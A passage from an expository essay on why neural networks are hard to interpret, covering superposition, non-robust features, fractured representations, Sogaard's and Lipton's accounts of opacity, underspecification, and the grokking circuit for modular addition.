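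In these networks, the hidden layer had no activation function, so it could be rotated freely. The researchers also trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, using ten features and five units. For each setting, they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were active at least half the time, each unit represented a single feature. When features were active between 20% and 50% of the time, three units still represented one feature each, while the other two shared the next three features. Below about 8%, every unit was polysemantic, meaning that it responded to several features.

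Networks can also compute with features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden units to output the absolute values of 100 features. The exact method, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), takes two units per feature, so 40 units can handle only 20 features this way. When each feature was active 0.1% of the time, every unit contributed to the outputs for many features, and the network still gave useful approximations.

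### Later tests and disputes

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced some of these results. The Redwood group found that the conditions for superposition depend strongly on the activation function. At DeepMind, Tom McGrath exactly solved the case of two features and one unit with no bias. He found that when both features are common and important, the best solution can be to give them the same direction, so that the network represents them identically.

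Large networks are harder to test because nobody has a list of their true features, but Elhage and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. InceptionV1, an image classifier, has more polysemantic units in its later layers, where features tend to be more specific and therefore rarer. They also found the first-layer units of language models extremely polysemantic, and suggested that these units distinguish rare meanings of a word, such as "die" in English and in German. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a similar pattern from Gurnee and colleagues, who found many features in superposition in early layers and dedicated units for high-level features in middle layers.

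The theory fits both the image classifier and the language models, but only because the researchers assumed that rare features were in the late layers of the classifier and the early layers of the language models. A stronger test would measure how rare the features are before predicting which layers have polysemantic units.

A shortage of units may not be the only cause of polysemantic units. The same survey describes a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can produce them even when there are more units than features. If this happens in large networks, a polysemantic unit is not proof of superposition, and adding units may not remove polysemanticity.

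The definition of a feature is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues use a working definition in which a feature is a property of the input that would reliably have its own unit in a large enough network. They admit that this is slightly circular. It also makes the central claim hard to check, because counting one network's features requires knowing what a larger one would do.

Superposition is still the standard explanation for polysemantic units. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes these units as a direct consequence of superposition, and adds that networks may reserve separate units for their most important or frequent features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) more cautiously ties superposition to features that are rarely active and a task that tolerates some interference.

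If this explanation is right, the features themselves may be easy to understand, and the hard part is finding their directions. Researchers try to find them with tools such as sparse autoencoders.

### Features that people don't use

Finding a feature's direction is less helpful if the feature means nothing to a person. The best evidence for such features comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs changed very slightly so that a network misclassifies them. For example, a network can label a photograph of a dog as a cat after a change too small for a person to notice.

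In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks make these errors because they rely on patterns that do predict the label but that people don't notice. Many researchers had treated the errors as flaws in the networks. For labels y of +1 and −1, Ilyas and colleagues call a feature f useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, and robust if this average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

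A feature can be both accurate and fragile. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and each pixel's brightness is 0.02 times the label (+1 or −1) plus independent random noise with a variance of 1. The sign of a single pixel matches the label only 51% of the time, so a person would see only noise. Averaging all the pixels reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, and the sign of the average matches the label about 98% of the time. If an adversary then shifts every pixel by 0.04 against the label, which is only a twenty-fifth of a pixel's standard deviation, the sign of the average is wrong about 98% of the time.

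To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only non-robust features should lead to the right answers:

1. They took a photograph from CIFAR-10, such as one of a dog, and picked a target class, such as "cat".
2. They changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary trained network classified the photograph as a cat.
3. They added the altered photograph to the new training set with the label "cat".

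To a person, the result looks like a set of ordinary photographs with wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on this set, then tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. It classified many of them correctly. The cat photographs in its training set were not reliably labelled "cat", so it must have learned from the small changes.

In one version of the training set, the researchers picked the target classes at random. In another, they gave each class a fixed target, so all dogs, for example, were labeled as cats. The second version is a harder test because the visible features consistently predict the wrong class, so a network that learned them would classify ordinary dogs as cats. According to the account of the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), networks still learned the non-robust features.

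Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment in the other direction, starting with a network trained to resist adversarial changes. For each training photograph, they took an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of the robust network had nearly the same values for both. The adjusted photographs should contain mainly the features that the robust network used. An ordinary network trained on them was accurate and also fairly resistant to adversarial changes. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one, the network trained on the resulting photographs was accurate but had almost no resistance.

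The altered photographs may simply pass on the quirks of the network that produced them. Ilyas and colleagues checked this for the adjusted photographs by training networks with other architectures, and got the same results. This makes simple copying of weights unlikely, though different architectures could still share some quirks.

Preetum Nakkiran also replied, constructing adversarial examples that don't rely on non-robust features. A network trained on them learns nothing useful about ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this and said that their results don't exclude other causes of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* accepts both explanations. It distinguishes examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights.

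Superposition may also contribute to networks' vulnerability to adversarial changes. In the triangle example, raising B and C by 0.2 each lowers the reading of A from 1 to 0.8, although A hasn't changed. In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that this vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. They asked whether useful non-robust features might be an artefact of superposition, but were reluctant to say how much it matters in real networks.

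Ilyas and colleagues concluded that explanations can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network only if the training changes too. I find this convincing for networks trained in the ordinary way. If a network relies on patterns that people can't see, an explanation that mentions only visible features such as ears and tails leaves out part of what the network uses, and making the explanation more natural would make it less accurate.

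People can understand some unexpected features once they see the evidence. The lipstick detector described earlier, for example, relied on people's eyes. Non-robust features are harder to understand because even a complete description of one, such as a list of 10,000 tiny weights, doesn't correspond to anything a person perceives.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network might also be hard to read because it handles one regularity in several unrelated parts of its structure. Kumar, Clune and colleagues looked for this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) by comparing pairs of networks that produce the same output. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures.

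Each picture on Picbreeder came from a small network that took a pixel's position and its distance from the centre as inputs and output the pixel's colour. Running the network on every position drew the whole picture. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program made the next generation by randomly changing their networks, sometimes adding units or connections. Visitors had no fixed target and could continue from each other's pictures, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

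These networks are unusually easy to inspect because the picture shows the output for every possible input, and the values of any hidden unit also form a picture.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then took a second network with the same layers, started it from random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. After 100,000 steps, the two networks' pictures looked identical.

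The hidden units of the two networks are very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists in later ones, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patchworks, and the two sides of the picture match only in the final layer.

The researchers also varied single weights to see how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink, but changing a weight in the trained network distorts the skull in ways that have no obvious meaning. Pairs of networks that draw a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. In the evolved apple network, one weight swings the stem from side to side, while in the trained one, a weight that changes the apple's size also changes the stem.

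Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' representations fractured, because separate parts of a network produce the two sides of the skull, and entangled, because one weight affects things that should be independent.

A rotation could make a tidy network look this disorderly, so the researchers tried to rule that out. They recomputed the hidden values along the directions in which they vary most, which made the patterns slightly more orderly but still far less clear than the evolved network's. They also varied random combinations of weights, which is equivalent to varying a single weight after a random rotation. The trained network's skull image still broke up, while the evolved network's still changed in recognisable ways. Networks trained with only ReLU units also had disorderly features.

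The comparison proves that correct outputs don't guarantee an orderly interior, even when the outputs are correct for every pixel. It says much less about how often large networks are disorderly, for several reasons:

- There were only three pictures, and earlier research had already shown that Picbreeder networks were well organised.
- People had chosen the evolved networks' ancestors over many generations, partly because their variations looked interesting. It isn't surprising that changing a weight produces variations that people find meaningful.
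- The trained networks saw one fixed picture. Nothing in their data showed that a mouth can open or that other skulls are also symmetrical.

Backpropagation may not be the cause either. In a 2011 study that Kumar and colleagues cite, Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce existing Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, with no people choosing along the way. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that aiming directly at a fixed target matters more than how the weights are changed. But gradient descent failed in all three attempts to draw the skull with the original, sparser network, even though weights that could draw it existed.

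Kumar and colleagues' evidence for large language models is mostly inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3, for example, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got such sums right, but the researchers reply that a model can always answer correctly and still be fractured, as the skull network shows. They are right, but this means that correct answers don't count against their hypothesis even though mistakes count for it, so the question can only be settled by looking inside the model.

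A few studies have looked inside trained networks. One examined a model trained on moves in the board game Othello and found many narrow rules instead of a general method for updating the board. A typical rule applied only if a player had just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied. As in a large ensemble of decision trees, each rule is easy to read, but there are too many to keep track of.

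Kumar and colleagues suggest that superposition is probably a consequence of fractured and entangled circuitry. The toy models are evidence against this as a general explanation, because storing features in overlapping directions gave those models the lowest loss. Even a perfect search for the best weights would therefore have produced superposition.

Lehman and Stanley (2026) later tested whether the internal difference has practical effects in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. They repeatedly trained networks on a variation of their task and then on the original again, using only part of the input range. In one task, networks that computed y = |x| trained only on inputs of zero or more and were then tested on negative inputs. Networks they had built by hand to use the function's symmetry forgot much less than networks trained from scratch. Evolved picture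 networks also forgot less than trained ones.

This result probably reflects entanglement more than fracture. The function aReLU(x) + bReLU(−x), with a = b = 1, is fractured because it computes |x| with separate units for positive and negative inputs. But the second unit is inactive on positive inputs, so training on them changes neither that unit nor b, and the network would forget nothing about negative inputs.

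### Units and directions that people can read

Some learned features are easy to understand. Elhage and colleagues describe units in the early layers of InceptionV1 that detect curves, and report that researchers have found similar units in many networks. This suggests that the features are not arbitrary. In word embeddings, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen", although researchers have questioned how much this example shows.

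The toy models help explain why some units are readable and others are not. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, which makes features more likely to line up with individual units, and common or important features are less likely to share a unit with other features. A network can therefore have a clear unit for curves but no clear unit for any particular breed of dog.

However, people often identify a unit's meaning from the inputs that activate it most strongly, which can make a unit that responds to several features seem to represent only one. In the absolute-value networks, many units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others, and Elhage and colleagues note that researchers have seen similar behaviour in language models. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 for a rare feature and 0.3 for three others, each ten times as common, and that the features rarely occur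 together. The unit's strongest responses would all come from the rare feature, but that feature would cause only about one in 31 of its activations.

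## Which properties of the network and its training cause opacity

Deep networks are large and nonlinear, their hidden units have no labels, and their training depends on the order of the examples. Any of these properties might make the networks opaque. Sogaard tries to separate their effects by adding each property to a model that people already understand.

### Adding one property at a time

Sogaard's test adds properties to a small decision tree or a small naive Bayes classifier, which people generally regard as transparent. If adding a property makes the model opaque, that property is a sufficient cause of opacity. Removing properties from a deep network would be a worse test, because the network may have several causes of opacity at once and could stay opaque after one is removed.

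One of his starting models is a decision tree that answers 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. This is XOR again, and anyone can follow the tree. He considers five properties and reaches these verdicts:

| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size (very many parameters) | Yes | No |
| Continuity (calculating with continuous values) | No | No |
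| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality (hidden variables without set meanings) | No | No |
| Incrementality (training on batches whose order matters) | No | Yes |

Neither continuity nor nonlinearity by itself makes a model opaque. The starting models are interpretable, even though naive Bayes calculates with continuous probabilities and the decision tree is nonlinear. A ReLU is also no harder to understand than an income tax charged at a flat rate above a threshold.

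Sogaard concludes that size causes inference-opacity but not training-opacity. Suppose a naive Bayes classifier judges a film review with eight positive words and four negative ones. A person can explain the result by saying that the eight words outweigh the four. If thousands of words each contribute a little, nobody can keep all the reasons in mind, even though each one is simple. The parameters are still easy to trace back to the data by counting.

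The perceptron shows why the order of training examples can matter. Suppose the training set contains the input (2, 1) with label +1 and the input (−1, −2) with label −1. The weights start at zero, and a score of zero counts as a mistake. The perceptron ends with weights of (2, 1) if it trains on (2, 1) first, and (1, 2) if it trains on (−1, −2) first. Either set of weights classifies both examples correctly, but the two sets give opposite answers for the new input (1, −1).

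Incrementality doesn't affect inference-opacity. Sogaard argues that a random number generator could, by an extraordinary coincidence, produce exactly the weights that another network reached through training. The two networks would be equally easy or hard to understand, although one had never seen any data.

Sogaard's claim that order-dependence causes training-opacity is less convincing. The perceptron's training is order-dependent, but its history is easy to explain because it has only two training examples. His own case of opacity is a two-parameter network trained on up to millions of examples in an unrecorded order, so the amount of data and the missing record also contribute. Training can also be opaque without being order-dependent. Gradient descent can add up the gradients over the whole training set before each update, which makes the order irrelevant, but nobody could look at the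 data and say how they produced a billion weights.

### What counts as size

Sogaard found no example in the literature of a small model that was inference-opaque, and proposes as a "bold empirical hypothesis" that none exists. Deep networks are a challenge to this hypothesis because a few units in many layers can compute a complicated function. Suppose each layer computes

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 0.5)

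for inputs between 0 and 1. The output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Ten such layers contain only 20 hidden units, but their combined output rises and falls 512 times. An input of 0.510 gives 0.24, while an input of 0.511 gives about 0.74.

Someone who notices the pattern can summarise this network as the same fold repeated ten times. If every layer had different weights, there might be no short summary, and a person could only work through the arithmetic.

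Sogaard would probably count this as size, since he says that a long sequence of ReLUs is hard to follow because it is long. He also accepts that one architecture may need a million parameters to express what another expresses with a thousand. But if size includes the number of steps and how the parameters interact, his hypothesis is close to the claim that complicated models are hard to understand, and the number of parameters is only a rough guide to opacity.

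Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes the size of a model from the amount of calculation behind one prediction. In a well-balanced decision tree with a million branches, a single prediction takes only about 20 questions, so a person could check it in a few minutes without understanding the whole tree.

### Hidden variables without meanings

Instrumentality is the property most closely related to learned features among Sogaard's five. Some philosophers argue that networks are opaque because their hidden units have no inherent meaning, while every branch of an ordinary decision tree refers to a property such as height or colour.

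Sogaard replies that scientists use hidden variables all the time. Mass, for example, is volume multiplied by density, and a decision tree that branches on mass is still easy to follow. Small Gaussian mixtures also seem transparent, although their components needn't match any category people had in mind. If a hidden unit combines too many inputs for a person to understand, Sogaard blames the number of inputs, which is again a matter of size.

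However, people already know what mass means. A fairer test would add a variable such as 0.7 × height − 1.3 × age + 0.4 × income. A person can calculate it and see whether each input raises or lowers the result, so a small tree that uses it is still transparent by Sogaard's definition. But they may not know why this combination predicts anything.

The philosopher Florian Boge thinks this second kind of ignorance is a separate problem. As Sogaard explains, Boge distinguishes how-opacity, which concerns how training changes a network's function in response to data, from what-opacity, which concerns what the network has learned. Boge argues that what-opacity doesn't reduce to how-opacity and is unique to deep networks.

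In a scientific model such as the equation for a weight bouncing on a spring, one symbol stands for friction and another for the frequency of the bounce, so a physicist can learn about the mechanism from the equation. A network trained to predict the weight's position might be just as accurate, but its parameters are only numbers that training adjusted until the outputs fit the data. On Boge's account, the network's meaning comes entirely from what people take its inputs and outputs to represent. Someone could follow every step of its calculation without learning anything about friction.

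Sogaard's best objection is to the claim that neural networks are unique. He lists other methods that can produce large models with hidden variables through order-dependent training. These include several kernel methods and online random forests, which update their decision trees as new examples arrive. If what-opacity comes from hidden variables without meanings, these models should have it too.

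This objection leaves open whether such variables make a large model harder to understand. Sogaard's test can't settle this, because it adds one property at a time to a small model and would miss any property that causes opacity only in large models. The relevant comparison is between two large models, one with named variables and one without.

For example, a naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters is too large to take in, but a person can still summarise its predictions by grouping the words. They might find that words about the acting raised a film's score by 3 and words about the plot lowered it by 1. To summarise a network this way, they would first have to discover what its hidden units respond to, and superposition can leave a unit with no single meaning. Both models are inference-opaque on a yes-or-no definition, but the naive Bayes classifier is much easier to summarise.

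Sogaard considers combinations of properties, but says that online random forests combine size, hidden variables and order-dependent training, and that random forests are "often said to be inherently inference-transparent". This description is hard to reconcile with his own conclusion that size alone makes a model opaque, and it conflicts with the F that Breiman gave random forests for interpretability.

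Hidden variables can lack set meanings without being learned features, as in a network whose first layer is random and fixed. In the teacher-student experiment on lazy training, the student that learned features was the easier one to interpret.

### Hand-built features can be opaque too

Whether a hand-built model is easier to understand than a network depends on what people want to understand about it. Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

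- **Simulatability:** a person can take in the whole model at once, or work through all the steps of a prediction in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training method well enough to prove, for example, that it will reach a unique solution even on a new dataset.

Linear models have a clear advantage only in algorithmic transparency. A linear model with enough inputs is too large to simulate, and one with heavily engineered features is not decomposable. The Fisher vector pipeline has both problems because it uses 327,680 heavily engineered features. Lipton cites a study of clinical data in which linear models nearly matched the accuracy of neural networks, but only after people engineered the features so heavily that the models were no longer decomposable.

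Even a weight on a meaningful input can mislead. Suppose a linear model predicts who will catch flu from inputs that include vaccination. If frail people are more likely to get vaccinated and the model has no information about age or health, the weight on vaccination may be positive, as if vaccination increased the risk. Adding age and immune deficiency as inputs can reverse the sign. The sign of the weight is therefore easy to understand but doesn't show how vaccination affects the risk.

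Lipton adds that deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed inputs, which people can understand. This is true of pixels and words, but the hidden units compute obscure intermediate steps from them, so the network is not decomposable. A linear model on Fisher vectors is not decomposable either, because its inputs are obscure, even though it combines them by a simple rule.

The comparison with hand-built systems therefore weakens the idea that networks are opaque because they learn their features. Still, a hidden unit lacks the exact definition and the reason for inclusion that come with an engineered feature.

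### Why training itself is hard to understand

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, look in the training process for the causes of opacity. They define learning opacity as not understanding how the weights change during training and the phenomena those changes produce. This definition is broader than Sogaard's training-opacity and includes, for example, not knowing what causes grokking, the delayed improvement on new data.

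They compare training to complex natural systems, such as weather and ecosystems, and identify three properties that make both hard to understand.

The first is sensitivity to starting conditions. A standard example from biology is the rule

xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

in which x represents the size of a population and each step is one generation. If x starts at 0.51, it is about 0.53 after ten generations. If it starts at 0.52, it is about 0.996.

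For neural networks, Stein and Raidl focus on the distribution from which engineers draw the starting weights, because they think it matters more than the weights' exact values. They cite one experiment in which changing the distribution's parameters changed the test error by up to 12 percentage points, and another in which a network trained successfully with one variance but not with another. They conclude that engineers often have to guess which starting weights will work.

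Training can be very sensitive to the variance of the starting weights, but people understand this setting well. For ReLU networks, a short calculation gives the standard value described earlier. People can't predict which features the network will learn from a particular set of random starting weights.

Feedback is the second property. Every weight affects the loss, and the loss gradient determines the next change to every weight. Stein and Raidl compare this to predators and prey, whose populations limit each other. They suggest that feedback may be one reason researchers lack a useful formula for the individual weights of a realistic network. Without such a formula, researchers have to generalise from experiments, and some of their results have not replicated.

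But researchers solved the two-layer linear network described earlier exactly, even though it has feedback between its layers. Realistic networks are harder to solve because they combine feedback among very many weights with nonlinear units and complicated data.

The third property is sensitivity to the training data. A network must be somewhat sensitive to its data to learn, but the effects can be surprising. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which researchers altered a single training image too slightly for a person to notice. Training on the altered set changed the predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

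The order of the training data matters too. In a 2009 experiment, researchers trained a network to classify rectangles, ellipses and triangles. Its performance on new images depended on whether they started with squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and on when they switched to more varied shapes.

A model doesn't have to be a neural network to be sensitive to the order of its training data or to the removal of a single example. The perceptron is linear, but what it learns depends on the order of its training examples. Recursive feature machines don't use backpropagation, but in the modular addition experiment, removing one training example greatly changed the result.

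Stein and Raidl argue that these three properties are essential to how networks learn, so some opacity may be irreducible. They suspect that the search for ways to reduce it, other than building interpretable models from the start, "might be a pipe dream". Their evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it shows only that people can't predict some details of training in advance. People may still be able to understand a finished network without knowing how training produced it. Sogaard's example of the randomly generated copy supports the same point.

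### Complexity and access

Simon and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that the main obstacle to a theory of deep learning is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". Researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient, and they know the exact rule that changes the weights. Scientists who study the brain or the climate have far less access to the systems they study.

The disagreement is partly about words. Simon and colleagues mean that nothing is hidden, while Sogaard calls a model opaque if experts can't explain it on inspection, even if they can inspect all of it. He agrees that a computer could print out every step of a network's calculation. Reading a billion weights at one per second would take about 32 years, and the reader would still not know what the network does.

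There is also a real disagreement about how much people can understand without following individual weights. Simon and colleagues point to regularities in quantities that summarise the whole network. One concerns the sharpness of the loss, meaning its curvature in the steepest direction. If the loss along that direction is ½su², where u is the distance from the minimum and s is the sharpness, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the distance according to

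u ← (1 − ηs)u

With a learning rate η of 0.1 and a sharpness of 19, each gradient descent step multiplies the distance from the minimum by −0.9, so the weights cross to the other side but end up closer. With a sharpness of 21, each step multiplies the distance by −1.1, so they end up farther away. The distance shrinks only if the sharpness is below 2/η, which is 20 here.

When researchers trained several networks on CIFAR-10 using the whole training set for each update, the sharpness rose to near this boundary of 2/η and stayed there, and training did not fail. Later work explained this with the loss's third derivatives, which cause growing oscillations to push the weights towards regions where the loss is less sharp.

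Simon and colleagues also cite research that models the whole course of this kind of training with smooth equations that penalise sharpness. Stein and Raidl are right that nobody has a simple formula for each weight, but researchers have found accurate, coarser descriptions despite the feedback.

Such descriptions don't necessarily make a network's answers easier to explain. For example, a large network's test loss falls predictably as engineers add computation, data and parameters, so they can forecast how accurate it will be without knowing any of the features it will learn. A good theory of training could remove much of the learning opacity that Stein and Raidl describe while barely reducing inference opacity.

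### Same accuracy, different behaviour

Measuring a model's accuracy precisely may still reveal little about how it works. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training set. These models can still differ in important ways on other data.

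Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two parameters. The transmission rate β is how many people an infected person would infect per day at the start, and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, the number of infections grows at a rate of

β − 1/D

per day, so early data can determine only this difference. Suppose the growth rate is 0.3. One possibility is β = 1.3 and D = 1, and another is β = 0.35 and D = 20. Both fit the early data equally well. If nobody intervenes, however, the first predicts that about 3% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 58%.

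Both of the model's parameters have clear meanings, and anyone can inspect its equations. D'Amour and colleagues fitted it by gradient descent and found that its forecast depended on the starting value of D. Underspecification is therefore a different problem from inference-opacity.

It also occurs in models with fixed features. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predicted eye pressure from genetic data. Many genetic variants tend to occur together, so each model used different representatives of the same groups of variants. The models were about equally accurate on British people who were not in the training set, but their accuracy varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The models' accuracy rankings on the two sets of people were only weakly correlated (0.135).

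Another example used networks with random, fixed first layers. Two such networks could have the same test error, but a small shift in the inputs, designed to harm one of them, roughly tripled its error and barely affected the other.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies' accuracies were nearly identical, at 75.9% with a spread of 0.11 percentage points. They then gave such groups of networks stress tests, such as images from a different source or with added distortions. In vision, medical imaging, language and health records, they found that networks with matching test scores behaved differently in the stress tests.

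Some models fail because they learn a shortcut that works on their training data. For example, one skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the labels, so any accurate model trained on the same images would be likely to use them. If identically trained networks fail in different ways, the training data can't be the whole explanation.

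Other evidence suggests that separately trained networks have a lot in common. Elhage and colleagues report that similar curve detectors appear in many image classifiers. Simon and colleagues list shared representations among the phenomena that recur across models. Even recursive feature machines learned nearly the same main direction as neural networks in the face-classification tasks.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because networks can share features but use them differently. Suppose two networks both detect an animal's shape and the texture of its fur, and each feature equals +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat on every test image. One network computes 0.6 × shape + 0.4 × texture, and the other 0.4 × shape + 0.6 × texture. Both classify every test image correctly. But given a picture of a cat with a dog's fur, the first network classifies it as a cat and the second as a dog.

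The networks may also share only their strongest features. Curve detectors are in the early layers, and the comparison with recursive feature machines covered only the main direction in the first layer. Two networks could match on these features and still differ in many weaker ones that affect unusual inputs.

Shared features would save work for someone trying to understand a network, because a feature found in one network would be worth looking for in the next. But because of underspecification, even networks with the same architecture, training data and accuracy may rely on that feature to different degrees.

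### Is backpropagation to blame?

Models trained without backpropagation can also be opaque, including large tree ensembles and million-parameter naive Bayes classifiers. Recursive feature machines even learn features without backpropagation, and their predictions are hard to interpret because each one adds up the input's similarities to the training examples, which may number in the thousands.

Backpropagation alone does not make a model opaque either. In a linear model, it reduces to multiplying the error by each input. Fitting the straight line in the first section this way, with small enough steps, gives weights that approach the ones from a formula and are just as easy to understand. Researchers have also used gradient descent to train more flexible models that people can read.

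In Sogaard's terms, adding backpropagation to a small transparent model does not make it opaque. But this test leaves out backpropagation's indirect effect on opacity through network size. Engineers could not have trained very large networks by gradient descent without an efficient way to compute gradients, and size is the only property Sogaard considers sufficient for inference-opacity.

Backpropagation also lets engineers train hidden units without specifying what each should represent. Engineers could supply labels for the hidden units and still use backpropagation, but they would need to know which intermediate concepts the task requires. They often don't know this, which is largely why end-to-end training became popular. If another algorithm could train billions of unlabelled hidden units as efficiently, the resulting models would probably be just as hard to understand.

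## Recovering the learned features after training

Nobody labels a network's hidden units during ordinary training, but researchers can try to work out afterwards what the units represent. If they succeed, learned features are opaque only until someone does that work. Researchers have succeeded almost completely with small networks that do modular arithmetic. In large language models, they have found many features that people can name, and have changed the models' answers by altering those features, but they can explain only fragments of what the models do.

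### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150 and the answer is 37. Transformers are the design behind today's language models. This one had one layer, with 512 hidden units and about 227,000 weights. Each number had its own input unit, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

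There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose sharply to nearly 100%. Recursive feature machines showed the same delay, called grokking, on a similar task.

The trained network adds numbers much as one adds hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network doesn't have to calculate the remainder separately because a full turn leads back to the same position.

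In the network, the first weights turn each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The attention layer and the hidden units then combine the two numbers:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, the output weights use these to compute a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

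The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, however, some wrong answers score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14 come to 112, nearly a full turn. The network added the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

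Nanda and colleagues found this method by taking the Fourier transform of the network's weights, which expresses them as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present in the first layer's weights, and the later layers used five of those six.

A regular pattern in the weights could be a by-product that the network doesn't use. To check, the researchers altered the trained network and measured the loss.

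| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 hidden units with formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the parts of the hidden layer that carry the five frequencies to the output | 5.27 |

Without the five frequencies, the network's loss was higher than 4.73, the loss from guessing equally among all 113 answers. With only those frequencies, it did slightly better than the full network, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. The formulas, which use sines and cosines of a single frequency, account for more than 85% of the variation in each of 433 units. They fit the other 79 units less well, so a little of the network remains unexplained.

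Knowing the method also let the researchers explain the sudden improvement. At each stage of training, they measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies, and how well it would do on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it gradually came to rely on the five frequencies instead, although its accuracy on new pairs barely changed. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the general method, and accuracy on new pairs jumped. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise describes grokking as a competition between a part of the network that memorises and a part that generalises.

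### Other networks, other methods

Zhong and colleagues found that some networks learn a different algorithm for modular addition, as summarised in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024). They named this algorithm "pizza" and the method above "clock". A single network can contain several algorithms in parallel.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews further differences between networks. Networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there were distinct numbers to add, one-layer transformers used far fewer, and changing the training settings changed the circuits. The paper still argues that one abstract algorithm covers all these cases. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the approach to other group operations, such as combining permutations, and *Towards Empirical Interpretation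 of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) extended it to polynomials.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed harder to interpret because of an artefact of applying the same Fourier transform to them. Researchers had found nearly every frequency instead of a handful, and the networks seemed to use a different and less readable algorithm.

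A small example with the number 7 shows why. When divided by 7, the successive powers of 3 leave the remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and then repeat. To find the remainder of 5 × 6, one can add the positions of 5 and 6 in this list, which are 5 and 3, to get 8. The list repeats every six entries, so position 8 holds the same number as position 2, which is 2. Direct multiplication agrees, since 30 leaves a remainder of 2. A transformer trained to multiply with 113 in place of 7 arranges the numbers around a circle in this kind of order. Under a transform that uses the same order, the weights again contain only a few frequencies.

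The network was readable all along, but only in coordinates that suited the task. Mathematicians already knew such coordinates for addition and multiplication, but nobody knows them in advance for a language model.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such coordinates from examples. It takes the list of values x that a trained model produces at one layer, rewrites it as a combination of features from a large dictionary, and tries to use as few of them as possible. Its standard form is

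f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

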